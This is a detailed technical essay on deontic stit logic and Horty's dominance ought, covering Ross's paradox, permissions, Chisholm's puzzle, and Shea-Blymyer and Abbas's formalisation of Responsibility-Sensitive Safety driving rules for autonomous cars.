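Bartha objects to the example because the history in which the gambler wins is best only for the gambler. If the bookie's money counts equally, one's gain is the other's loss, and all four histories are equally good. Since the agent does not gamble in all of them, it no longer follows that the agent ought to gamble. But Bartha says the example is easy to repair. Suppose the choice is whether to ban or allow research that might give everyone cheap energy or might cause a nuclear disaster. The best history is then best for everyone, and on the Meinong–Chisholm view whoever is choosing still ought to allow the research, whatever the risk.

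McNamara's deeper objection to Horty concerns the principle that whatever is necessary for something that ought to be also ought to be. The agent can win only by gambling, so in Horty's analysis, if it ought to be that the agent wins, it also ought to be that the agent gambles. McNamara says philosophers have widely questioned this principle and regrets that Horty does not discuss it. If the principle fails for "ought to be", someone who accepts the Meinong–Chisholm view can agree that winning would be ideal without agreeing that the agent ought to gamble.

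The principle follows from defining "it ought to be that A" as "A is true on all the best histories", so rejecting the principle means rejecting that definition. McNamara offers a separate reason to reject the definition. It is already certain that some children will die of starvation, yet this ought not to be the case. Horty's definition rules out this judgment because it implies that only what is still possible ought to be the case.

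The gambling problem therefore refutes the Meinong–Chisholm view only given a particular account of "ought to be". Defenders of the view could adopt a different account, but it would need to explain why it is not the case that the agent ought to gamble. The obvious explanation is that the gamble might lose. An account that reflects this risk evaluates the gamble by all the histories it leaves open, which is also how Horty evaluates actions. Whether or not the view can be defended this way, designers should not make a machine's duties depend only on how well things could go.

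Some logicians use an intermediate notion, which links an obligation to a particular agent without requiring the agent to bring the result about. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* distinguishes this notion from a stronger one that adds this requirement and corresponds to Horty's dominance ought.

### What follows from the definition

In DAU with finitely many actions, an agent's obligations never conflict. Suppose α ought to see to it that A and also ought to see to it that ¬A. At least one action is optimal, and it would have to guarantee both. But every action contains at least one history, and A cannot be both true and false on it.

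The obligations of two agents cannot conflict either. Suppose α ought to see to it that A and β ought to see to it that ¬A. Then α has an optimal action that guarantees A, and β has one that guarantees ¬A. By independence, some history belongs to both actions, and A would have to be both true and false on it. So two cars cannot both have a duty to be first through the same gap. Shea-Blymyer counts the absence of conflicts as a flaw, because DAU therefore cannot effectively express true moral dilemmas.

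"Ought" also implies "can", in the sense that if α ought to see to it that A, some available action guarantees A. This is because every optimal action then guarantees A, and optimal actions are by definition available.

Obligations also combine. If every optimal action guarantees A and every optimal action guarantees B, then every optimal action guarantees A ∧ B. Obligations are also closed under consequence. If α ought to see to it that A, and B is true on every history through m on which A is true, then α ought to see to it that B, because every optimal action lies inside |A|_m, which lies inside |B|_m. A designer would want this property, because if a car ought to stop before the line and can stop in time only by braking now, it ought to brake now.

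All of α's obligations at a moment follow from a single one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduce a proposition a\*, which is true at m/h when the action α performs on h is optimal. Since the histories on which a\* is true are exactly those in the optimal actions,

⊙[α cstit: A] is equivalent to ∀(a\* → A).

This has the same form as Kanger's definition of obligation, □(d → p). Unlike Kanger's d, a\* can be explained in terms of choices and values, without mentioning duties, although someone still has to justify the values.

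### Ross's paradox and empty obligations

Closure under consequence has a notorious side effect, which the Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out. If you ought to post a letter, it follows that you ought to post it or burn it. This inference is valid in DAU because an action that guarantees "post" also guarantees "post or burn".

The conclusion sounds wrong because it seems to offer a choice. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians typically attribute this to how we interpret "or" in natural language. In DAU, the conclusion offers no choice because the duty to post the letter still holds. Burning the letter makes "post or burn" true but violates that duty.

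This is a good defence of the logic, but a designer can still misuse it. Suppose a program derives "wait or ram the van" from "wait" and passes only the derived obligation to a controller. The controller could then satisfy its whole specification by ramming the van. To prevent this, the designer should pass on the strongest obligation, which is to make a\* true. Giving up closure would block the inference, but the car could then no longer infer from its obligation to stop that it ought to brake.

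Tautologies are obligatory too. "The car brakes or does not brake" is true on every history, so every optimal action guarantees it. Technically, then, every agent always has obligations, though on the clear road α has only vacuous ones like this. This conflicts with von Wright's principle that there are no vacuous obligations, which he considered central to deontic logic.

An obligation to see to a tautology is harmless, but the same reasoning makes anything inevitable obligatory. If a car is skidding and every history through m contains a collision, DAU implies that the car ought to see to it that it collides. The car no longer has a duty to avoid the collision, because it can't avoid it. Shea-Blymyer objects that people can still reason about norms that nobody can meet.

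An engineer can filter out these obligations by counting only those that satisfy ⊙[α cstit: A] ∧ ¬∀A, which excludes whatever is inevitable. This removes the skidding car's duty to collide but does not restore its duty to avoid the collision. Ross's paradox remains, because "post or burn" is not inevitable as long as you can leave the letter on your desk.

### Having an obligation and meeting it

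Which actions are optimal depends on the moment m, not on which history through m occurs, so ⊙[α cstit: A] is true on every history through m or on none. Whether [α cstit: A] is true depends on the action α takes. α has an obligation if ⊙[α cstit: A] is true, and meets it if [α cstit: A] is also true. When the cyclist is beside the van, α is obligated not to pass, even on the histories on which it passes and so fails to meet the obligation. This is consistent because ⊙[α cstit: A] does not imply A.

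In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's tree of six histories, an outcome can be good even though the agent has not met its obligation. They assign 10 to both histories in K₂, the action of dropping back from the truck, and values between 3 and 9 to the four in K₁, the action of following closely. Dropping back dominates following closely and guarantees that the car never hits the truck, so the car ought to see to it that it never does.

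- On h₅, the car drops back and meets the obligation.
- On h₄, it follows closely and hits the truck, so it violates the obligation.
- On h₁, it follows closely and never hits the truck, but it still violates the obligation, because following closely did not guarantee this.

A test that counts only collisions would therefore miss the violation on h₁. To find it, an engineer needs to know what else could have happened after the car chose to follow closely.

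An agent can also meet one obligation while violating another. Suppose α is waiting behind the van with the cyclist beside it and could also reverse onto the pavement, which has a value of 1 whatever β does. Reversing guarantees that α does not pass, so it meets the obligation not to pass. But waiting dominates reversing and is still the only optimal action, so α also ought to wait, and reversing violates this second obligation. Only an optimal action meets every obligation α has at m.

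## Prohibition, refraining and permission, tested on traffic rules

A rule against collisions can require a car to prevent them, or only not to bring one about. DAU has a formula for each requirement, and the two lead to different verdicts when a collision is possible but not certain, as is usually the case on a road. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had to choose between the formulas when they translated the driving rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) into DAU.

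### Preventing an outcome and not bringing it about

An agent α has a duty to prevent A if ⊙[α cstit: ¬A] is true, that is, if every optimal action rules A out. It has a duty not to bring A about if ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: A]] is true. In that case an optimal action may leave A possible, as long as A is not a guaranteed result of the action.

On the clear road, α can again wait behind the parked van or pull out, and β can yield or drive on. Now α can also ram the van, which has value 0 whatever β does. A means that α collides with something. Waiting rules out a collision, pulling out risks one, and ramming the van guarantees one. As before, waiting and pulling out are both optimal, so α has no duty to prevent a collision. But α has a duty not to bring one about, which it violates only by ramming the van.

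A duty to prevent A entails a duty not to bring A about, since an action that rules A out does not guarantee A. The converse fails in the clear road case, and it also fails when A is inevitable. No action can rule out something inevitable, so α has no duty to prevent A. But no agent sees to something inevitable in the dstit sense, so α still has a duty not to bring A about and meets it whatever it does.

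Like cstit and dstit, neither formula represents probabilities. A designer who only forbids a car from bringing about collisions therefore tolerates any risk of collision short of certainty.

### Refraining from refraining

In stit logic, an agent α refrains from seeing to A when it sees to it that it does not see to A, written [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: A]]. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* describes this as a non-acting embedded in an acting. Because the outer operator is dstit, α refrains from A only if it could have seen to A. When α waits behind the van, it refrains from colliding, since it could have rammed the van. A car with a dead engine could not have rammed the van, so it does not count as refraining.

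Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also describe the duty not to bring A about as a form of refraining. But the outer operator in the formula for this duty is cstit, so an agent can comply simply because it has no power to bring A about.

Von Wright defined refraining more directly, saying that α refrains from A when α is able to see to A and does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, this definition and the nested one are provably equivalent in Horty's framework. The equivalence also gives a short proof that refraining from refraining is the same as doing. Let D stand for [α dstit: A] and R for [α dstit: ¬D], so R means "α refrains from A". As before, ∃D means that D is true on at least one history through m.

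1. R is equivalent to ¬D ∧ ∃D. D is true on every history in an action or on none of them, so if D is false, α's action guarantees ¬D. The other condition of dstit is that ¬D was not inevitable, which is what ∃D means.
2. By the same reasoning, refraining from refraining, [α dstit: ¬R], is equivalent to ¬R ∧ ∃R.
3. Suppose ¬R ∧ ∃R is true. By step 1, ∃R implies ∃D. If D were false, ¬D ∧ ∃D would be true, and so would R. But R is false, so D is true.
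4. Suppose instead that D is true. Then R is false, by step 1. D also implies that A fails on some history, and the action containing that history does not guarantee A. On that history α refrains from A, so ∃R is true, and so is ¬R ∧ ∃R.

Step 4 depends on the fact that A is avoidable exactly when some available action does not guarantee it. Ruhr University Bochum's course notes *Session 9* use this fact to give an alternative definition of dstit. The proof is easy because dstit concerns a single moment of choice. In the earlier stit theory of Belnap and Perloff, the subject of *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994), the same equivalence was only a conjecture. It holds in that theory if no agent makes infinitely many choices in a finite time.

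### What weak permission permits

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define permission as the absence of a duty to the contrary:

P[α cstit: A] is short for ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A].

Logicians call this weak permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say it means that α can ensure A without violating any obligations, but their definition requires only that some optimal action leaves A possible. On the clear road, pulling out leaves a collision possible, so α is weakly permitted to see to a collision. Yet α can ensure a collision only by ramming the van, which violates its duty not to bring one about.

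The formula that matches their explanation is ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]]. It is true when some optimal action guarantees A. Only optimal actions meet all of α's obligations, so we can call this a permission to ensure A. The table compares the two duties and the two permissions.

| Case | Duty to prevent A | Duty not to bring A about | Weak permission | Permission to ensure A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
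| Every optimal action rules A out | yes | yes | no | no |
| Some optimal action leaves A open, but none guarantees it | no | yes | yes | no |
| Some optimal action guarantees A, which was avoidable | no | no | yes | yes |
| A is inevitable | no | yes, trivially | yes | yes |

The second row is the dangerous one for a designer because weak permission there means only that α may take a risk, and a program could wrongly treat it as permission to cause A.

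The two permissions coincide when the formula is about whether α sees to something. Such a formula has the same truth value on every history in an action, so an action that leaves it possible also guarantees it.

### Permission to choose

A learner who is told "you may turn left or right" normally concludes that both turns are allowed. Logicians call this free-choice permission. Weak permission does not capture it, because an optimal action that leaves a left turn possible also leaves "left or right" possible, even if every optimal action rules out a right turn.

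It would be a mistake to add a principle that permission for "A or B" implies permission for each. Permission for A already implies permission for "A or B", whatever B is. With the new principle, permission for A would therefore imply permission for B, so a car permitted to turn left would also be permitted to ram the van.

*Free Choice Permission in STIT* instead defines free choice separately. An agent has a free choice between A and B if it may see to A ∧ ¬B and may also see to B ∧ ¬A. Suppose the only optimal action is to brake and sound the horn together. The car may then brake and may sound the horn, but it has no free choice between them because it may not do one without the other.

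The paper defines free choice permission using a permission that is the dual of one of Horty's oughts. If we use weak permission here, the definition still gives α a free choice between β yielding and β driving on, because waiting behind the van is optimal and leaves both outcomes open. But that choice is β's. Using permission to ensure A instead avoids this result, because α can guarantee neither outcome.

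### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing to guarantee that nobody will hit it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from this fact and remark that forbidding such situations would mean leaving the car in the parking lot. They want a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, RSS, is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care.

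They also doubt that testing alone could establish safety. By their estimate, it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

RSS formalises five rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Never make a reckless cut-in.
3. Wait for others to give you the right-of-way instead of taking it.
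4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a sixth rule to the five: a car need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. They take it from a passage in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject overcautious driving.

The mathematics behind rule 1 is a formula for the minimum safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

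d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate B while the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a for time ρ and then brakes at the rate b. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of ρ = 0.3 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe distance is about 34 metres.

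When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b once ρ has passed, which RSS calls a proper response. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) summarised this as a requirement to brake as hard as possible. That is too strict, because b is lower than the front car's maximum braking rate.

Hasuo proves that if the rear car starts at a safe distance and carries out the response, it does not hit the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove RSS safe in the direction of travel. The guarantee holds only if the front car never brakes harder than B. If B had no limit, the safe distance in the example would rise to about 59 metres, and every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, which in stit terms would mean deciding which histories to leave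 out of the tree.

Mobileye describes RSS as the basis of its autonomous vehicles' driving policy in an undated page, *responsibility sensitive safety unwritten rules of the road*. Hasuo also mentions efforts to use it in the IEEE 2846 standard, but notes that the logical foundations of RSS are largely unexplored. The five rules are informal, and each safety proof has to turn them into mathematical conditions for one driving scenario.

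### "Do not hit someone from behind"

Let φ mean that α collides with the car ahead. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider both kinds of prohibition:

- RSS1: ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]. α has a duty to prevent the collision.
- RSS1r: ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]. α has a duty not to bring it about.

In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas preferred RSS1r to RSS1 because they thought RSS1 would stay in force even when a collision was unavoidable, and engineers cannot design a controller to meet an impossible duty. In 2021, they concluded instead that RSS1 ceases to hold once a collision is inevitable, whereas RSS1r continues to hold and is trivially satisfied. The later account is correct, because no optimal action can prevent an inevitable collision. They still think RSS1r may have an advantage, because a car using it might not need a proof engine to work out whether the duty has lapsed.

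Their stronger argument for RSS1r is that hardly any present action can guarantee that there will be no collision for the rest of the journey, so a car would violate RSS1 repeatedly and trivially. In DAU, however, the car would have no such duty to violate, because "ought" implies "can", and this is no better for a designer who wanted the car to have the duty.

A present action cannot guarantee this much, because other drivers may do something unexpected, and α itself may brake now but later accelerate into the car ahead. RSS makes assumptions about other drivers, and it requires a proper response from α every time the distance becomes unsafe. Its safety theorem is therefore about a strategy, which covers a whole series of choices. Because cstit is about a single choice, RSS1 requires that one choice to guarantee what RSS proves only for the series.

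RSS1r avoids that difficulty but permits too much. The car in the earlier example complies with it by following the truck closely, even on the history in which it hits the truck. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a lower-level controller, which makes decisions more often, could prevent all collisions. RSS1r would then contribute little to the car's safety.

A car can also escape both duties through its own fault. If α tailgates the truck until it can no longer stop in time, RSS1 lapses and RSS1r becomes trivial. RSS handles this by evaluating whether α responded properly from the moment the distance became unsafe. An engineer using DAU would likewise have to check α's duties at earlier moments. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left this to a test engineer as a separate debugging task.

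The formula φ also covers some collisions for which the rear car is not to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of two cars driving slowly up a hill. The front car slows down, rolls backwards and hits the car behind. They hold the front car responsible, but φ is still true.

### Reckless cut-ins

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write ψ for a non-reckless cut-in and ψ_r for a reckless one, and formalise rule 2 as

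⊙[α cstit: □((ψ ∨ ψ_r) → ¬ψ_r)].

This means that α ought to see to it that whenever it cuts in, it does not do so recklessly. The part inside the box is false exactly when ψ_r is true, so the formula is equivalent to the shorter ⊙[α cstit: □¬ψ_r], which omits ψ.

The 2020 version used ∀□ instead of □, which made the duty useless. The truth of ∀□¬ψ_r depends on all histories through m, including those that α's choice excludes, so α's choice cannot affect it. α would have had the duty only if no possible future contained a reckless cut-in, in which case the prohibition would have been unnecessary.

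Neither version defines "reckless", which is the difficult part. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous if two cars are too close both along the road and across it, and RSS defines a safe sideways distance much as it defines a safe following distance. A designer could use this to define a cut-in as reckless if the car's own sideways movement makes the situation dangerous.

### Right-of-way

Rule 3 forbids drivers from taking the right-of-way but does not require anyone to give it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that traffic could then come to a standstill, so they split the rule into a prohibition and a positive duty.

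For the prohibition, let p_α mean that α drives through the area where the cars' paths conflict. α takes the right-of-way if it drives through without everyone else giving way. In their first attempt, α ought to see to it that it does not do this:

⊙[α cstit: ¬p_α ∨ (everyone else gives way to α)].

They then prove that if α ought to ensure A ∨ B, and A is false on every history, then α ought to ensure B. Every optimal action guarantees A ∨ B, and A is never true, so every optimal action guarantees B. Now suppose α is skidding on a wet road and cannot avoid driving through, so that ¬p_α is false on every history. α then ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, which is an unreasonable obligation for a skidding car.

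They therefore replace the formula with ⊙[α cstit: □(¬g_α → ¬p_α)], where g_α means that α has been granted the right-of-way. They describe this as a more passive attitude, because α stays out of the way until the others let it through. But ¬g_α → ¬p_α is equivalent to ¬p_α ∨ g_α, so the same theorem applies. If α will inevitably slide through the junction at the next moment, it ought to see to it that it has the right-of-way by then. The new formula no longer mentions the other drivers, but α still depends on them for the right-of-way.

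In practice, the unreasonable duty may never arise. If the other drivers are free to refuse, α has no action that guarantees that they give way. No optimal action then satisfies the original prohibition either, so the skidding car does not have that duty. The problem arises if a designer requires the prohibition to hold at every moment, because the only models that meet this requirement are those in which a skidding car can make the others give way.

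Replacing the prohibition with a duty not to bring about the taking of right-of-way would excuse the skidding car. But it would also excuse a car that drives into the junction hoping the others will give way, because they might. It would be better to impose the original duty only when the car can stay out of the junction.

For the positive duty, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a group obligation, which belongs to several agents jointly. The group of all cars ought to see to it that at least one of them has the right-of-way. In their 2021 model, however, simple facts such as g_α depend only on the moment, so no choice can change them at that moment. The formula therefore needs an operator such as "next" to constrain what the group does.

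RSS also requires g_α to mean more than that α's light is green. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate rule 3 with a car that has a green light while another car is stuck in the junction. The car with the green light must brake if it has enough distance. If a green light were enough for g_α to hold, the prohibition would let α drive into the other car.

### Assertive driving

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed their minds about the sixth rule. In 2020, a car that wanted to change lanes ought to refrain from waiting for the right-of-way, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote that RSS sometimes requires a car to force its way in. In 2021 they made this a permission:

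P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: g_α R ¬p_α]] / w_α).

The part after the slash is the condition that α wants to change lanes. The operator R, "release", describes the waiting. g_α R ¬p_α means that α stays out of the other lane up to and including the moment it is granted the right-of-way, or forever if that never happens. The whole formula means that, under this condition, α is permitted not to see to it that it waits in this way.

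A permission is closer to the original, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticise overcautious driving but do not oblige a car to be assertive. The formula also fits Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's explanation of permission, because it describes α's own choice.

But their version of rule 3 makes this permission almost useless to α. Every optimal action has to guarantee that α never moves over before it is granted the right-of-way, although assertive driving was supposed to let it do so. Unless α is bound to wait anyway, the most it can do is move over at the moment the right-of-way is granted.

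In 2020 they put forward a proposition that the right-of-way prohibition and the obligation not to wait both hold in a model if every optimal action contains a history on which α goes ahead without the right-of-way, provided that α can avoid that history later. But by the definition of the dominance ought, a single such history in an optimal action makes the prohibition false. Their 2021 discussion of RSS omits the proposition.

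The conflict comes from using g_α for two different things. In RSS, a perfect gap is one so large that the other cars can carry on exactly as they were. When the others give way, they slow down, so the gap was not perfect. RSS also lets a car without priority merge at a junction if the car with priority can stop in time. A designer could therefore use two separate propositions:

- "The others can still brake in time" would be the condition for moving over.
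- "The others do not have to change their motion" would describe the perfect gap that α need not wait for.

With these definitions, the prohibition and the permission are compatible.

### Accidents between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main criticism of RSS is that it allows a self-driving car to facilitate accidents between other cars. One example is the car from earlier whose repeated braking leads a third car to run into the second. In another, α cuts across two lanes and startles another driver, who swerves into someone else. They let φ mean that two other cars have an accident, take [α dstit: φ] to mean that α facilitates it, and argue as follows:

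1. RSS makes a car responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and other cars.
2. So RSS allows α to refrain from refraining from facilitating φ.
3. Refraining from refraining is the same as doing.
4. So RSS allows α to facilitate φ.

Step 3 is correct but adds nothing. Since the two formulas are equivalent, allowing α to refrain from refraining already means allowing it to facilitate the accident. The argument therefore depends on step 1 and on the translation of "facilitate".

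For step 1, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite two remarks by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but these are about computation, not responsibility for accidents between others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a car can work out its proper response to each other car separately, in what they call star-shape calculations. On a single-lane road, each response limits the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. But Hasuo concludes from RSS that a vehicle that respects the five rules is not responsible for an accident, and presents this as an answer to manufacturers' uncertainty about liability. If courts used RSS this way, a car that complied with it could set off an accident between others without being held responsible. Step 1 is therefore a fair account of how people might use RSS, even though the cited remarks do not support it.

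The translation of "facilitate" is a bigger problem, because [α dstit: φ] requires α's action to guarantee the accident. A car that follows RSS can hardly do that if everyone else has followed it too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions on a multi-lane road if all cars always respond properly, and they argue that this extends to junctions. The rules also limit how hard α may brake when the car behind is too close. So if the others have responded properly until now and can continue to do so, every action that complies with RSS leaves open a history with no accident. Since φ is false on that history, α has not seen to it that φ, and so does not facilitate the accident on Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's own definition.

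The criticism does apply when other drivers have already broken the rules. Suppose the third car is following the second so closely that it cannot stop in time. If α brakes hard, but within the limit, and the second car has no alternative to braking, the crash behind α may become unavoidable. [α dstit: φ] can then be true even though α has complied with RSS.

Rule 5 does not prevent this. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set the rule aside as too vague to formalise, but RSS defines it in some detail. If another car has not responded properly to a dangerous situation between it and α, α must take an evasive manoeuvre, provided one is available that is consistent with its proper responses to all the other cars. In an example from Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety*, a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks the rules about lane lines,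 as long as it does not cause another collision. The formal definition covers dangers between α and another car, so it does not require α to brake more gently to prevent a crash between two cars behind it.

So RSS has a gap, although a smaller one than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas claim. It does not prohibit making accidents between others unavoidable, or merely making them more likely. The latter is what "facilitate" normally means, and cstit and dstit cannot express it.

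Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider what would happen if RSS filled the gap by also requiring a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. The car might then have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car in front. To resolve such conflicts, it would have to consider all the surrounding vehicles together, which takes more computation and requires a different proof of safety. A duty to protect other drivers from each other would create the same difficulty.

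## Obligations under conditions and over time

The dominance ought is unconditional and applies at a single moment. But many traffic rules are conditional, and some cover what to do after breaking another rule. A car's duties also change as it acts. DAU has a second operator for conditional duties, and its tree of moments shows how duties change over time.

### Duties that hold under a condition

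Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write ⊙([α cstit: A]/B) for "given that B, α ought to see to it that A". Three steps determine whether this is true at a moment m:

1. Keep the actions that are compatible with B, meaning that B is true on at least one of their histories.
2. Compare these actions by dominance, ignoring every history on which B is false. So K′ is at least as good as K if K ∩ S ∩ |B|_m ≤ K′ ∩ S ∩ |B|_m for every background state S.
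3. The conditional ought is true if every action that is still undominated guarantees A.

An action can pass the first step without guaranteeing B. This matters because no present action guarantees B when B depends on other agents or on what α does later.

On the clear road, waiting behind the parked van is worth 5 if β yields and 4 if β drives on, while passing is worth 8 if β yields and 0 if β drives on. Given that β yields, we compare only 5 with 8, so α ought to pass. This conditional ought differs from the formula "if β yields, then ⊙[α cstit: pass]". To evaluate the ought in that formula, we still compare all the histories, including those where β drives on, so neither action dominates and α has no duty to pass. So on a history where β yields, the conditional ought is true and the "if … then" formula is false.

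The two can also differ when α has an unconditional duty. Suppose a cyclist is beside the van, so that waiting is worth 5 or 4 and passing is worth 3 or 0. α's only other option is to ram the van, which is worth 0 either way. α ought to wait, so "if α does not wait, then α ought to wait" is true. But once waiting is ruled out, passing dominates ramming, so given that α does not wait, it ought to pass.

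The third step requires an action to guarantee A on all its histories, even those on which B is false. On the clear road, α ought to pass given that β yields, but α has no obligation under the same condition to see to it that there is no collision, because passing would lead to a collision if β drove on. A controller therefore needs to verify that β will yield before it acts on the conditional duty to pass.

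The definition also has a gap. An action automatically passes the test in any background state where B is false on all of the action's histories, because there is nothing to compare. The numbers in this table are the values of the histories on which B is true, and a dash means there are none.

| α's action | State S₁ | State S₂ | State S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ | 1 | – | 2 |
| K₂ | 2 | 1 | – |
| K₃ | – | 2 | 1 |

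K₂ dominates K₁, K₃ dominates K₂, and K₁ dominates K₃. Every action is therefore dominated, so every conditional ought with the condition B is trivially true, including contradictory ones. This can't happen if B is only about α's present choice or only about the others' simultaneous choices. An engineer who uses a condition that mixes the two should check that at least one action is undominated.

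### Chisholm's puzzle

A contrary-to-duty obligation is an obligation that applies because the agent has broken another one. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic has trouble with such obligations. His puzzle consists of four sentences:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
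- He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the obvious translations are Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two imply Ot and the last two imply O¬t, but standard deontic logic does not allow both.

Changing the translations doesn't help. If we write the second sentence as g → Ot, the conflict disappears, but this formula follows from ¬g alone, so it would be true of anyone who stays at home. If we write the third sentence as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og.

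In DAU, we can translate the second and third sentences as conditional oughts. Suppose Jones makes both decisions at once, and the values are as follows.

| | Tells them | Does not tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | 4 | 3 |
| Does not go | 1 | 2 |

The best action is to go and tell them, so Jones ought to go. Given that he goes, he ought to tell them, since telling has value 4 and not telling has value 3. Given that he does not go, he ought not to tell them, since not telling has value 2 and telling has value 1. These three obligations are consistent with his staying at home, and by changing the values we can make any one of them false while the other two stay true.

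DAU avoids the conflict because a conditional ought does not become unconditional when its condition comes true. Even on a history on which Jones stays at home, his unconditional duty is to go and tell them. This is reasonable as long as he can still go. Once it is too late to go, only histories on which he stays at home remain, and he then has an unconditional duty not to tell them. The hard case is when Jones has to phone now and will decide later whether to go.

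### Overtaking and getting back

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave a driving example of a contrary-to-duty obligation in 2020. A car, α, is behind a slower car and can either stay in its lane or overtake by moving into the oncoming lane, which risks a head-on collision. If α moves out, it reaches a later moment m′, where it can return to its own lane or stay in the oncoming lane and eventually crash.

Suppose staying behind is worth 10, moving out and getting back is worth 5, and a crash is worth 0. At m, staying behind dominates moving out, so α ought to stay behind. If α moves out anyway, then at m′ getting back dominates staying out. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model, getting back takes at most two time steps, so α ought to see to it that α is back within two steps. Both obligations follow from the same values, without a separate rule for cars already in the wrong lane.

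A conditional ought at m would not give this result. Given that α moves out, moving out is the only action left, but it does not guarantee that α gets back, because α could still choose to stay out. So at m it is false that, given that it moves out, α ought to see to it that it gets back, and the duty to get back arises only at m′.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the example to argue that temporal logic is not enough. An engineer could tell the car to satisfy a formula such as "on some path, the car changes lanes within the next two steps". They object that this formula is too permissive at m, where the car should not change lanes at all, and too restrictive at m′, where it may also change lanes immediately. But the objection only shows that one badly chosen formula fails. LTL formulas like the ones Alechina and colleagues wrote for the privacy act could distinguish staying behind from moving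 out and getting back. DAU's advantage is instead that it derives the second duty from a ranking, although someone still has to supply the ranking.

The derivation can also produce duties that nobody intended. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that if every history on which α stays behind also satisfies some limit on the motor's energy consumption, then α also ought to see to it that the limit is met, even if energy played no part in assigning the values.

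### Why "good" and "bad" are not enough values

In the overtaking example, histories have three different values. Van Berkel (2023) shows in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* why two would be too few. He looks only at duties the agent could break, which he calls deliberative obligations.

In his example, John and Paul have fallen out, and each ought to try to work things out. If both try, each ought then to thank the other. If either of them fails to try, each ought to get help from friends. Van Berkel assigns these values:

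- If both try, a history is worth 4 if at least one of them says thank you and 3 if neither does.
- Otherwise, it is worth 2 if at least one of them gets help and 1 if neither does.

These numbers do not quite work. If Paul does not try, John's trying and his not trying each leave histories worth 1 and 2. Under Horty's comparison, a set with values 1 and 2 is not even as good as itself, so trying does not dominate not trying, and John has no duty to try. The example works if one failure to try is less bad than two. For instance, the later choices could lead to values of 6 or 5 if both try, 4 or 3 if only one does, and 2 or 1 if neither does.

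Now suppose every history is worth either 1 or 0. For both men to have a duty to try, every history on which neither tries must be at most as good as every history on which just one does, and these must be at most as good as every history on which both do. There are two possibilities:

- Some history on which neither tries is worth 1. Then every history on which both try is worth 1 too. After both have tried, all their actions are equally good, so they have no duty to say thank you that they could break.
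- Every history on which neither tries is worth 0. Then after both have failed, all their actions are equally bad, and they have no breakable duty to get help.

Either way, one of the later duties disappears. Because values belong to whole histories, no breakable duty can arise further along those branches either.

The problem appears only when formulas can refer to later moments. According to van Berkel, Murakami proved in 2005 that Horty's logic without temporal operators has the same valid formulas whether histories have two values or many. A modeller could keep two values by assigning new ones at each moment, but the model would then no longer show that making up for a breach is worse than never committing it. So if a designer scores each complete run of a machine only as a pass or a fail, the machine has no duty to limit the damage once all its possible remaining runs are fails.

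### Which duties carry over

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also looked for general rules about which duties an agent still has at the next moment. In their example, someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If he does not go today, it seems that he ought to go tomorrow. The table lists five candidate rules. As before, a\* means that α's present action is optimal.

| If this is true now | then this is true at the next moment | Valid? |
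|---|---|---|
| ⊙[α cstit: XA] | ⊙[α cstit: A] | no |
| ⊙[α cstit: ◇A] ∧ ¬[α cstit: ◇A] ∧ X∃[α cstit: ◇A] | ⊙[α cstit: ◇A] | no |
| ⊙[α cstit: XA] ∧ a\* | ⊙[α cstit: A] | yes |
| ⊙[α cstit: ◇A] ∧ a\* ∧ ∀¬A | ⊙[α cstit: ◇A] | yes |
| ⊙[α cstit: A ∨ XB] ∧ [α cstit: ¬A] ∧ a\* | ⊙[α cstit: B] | yes |

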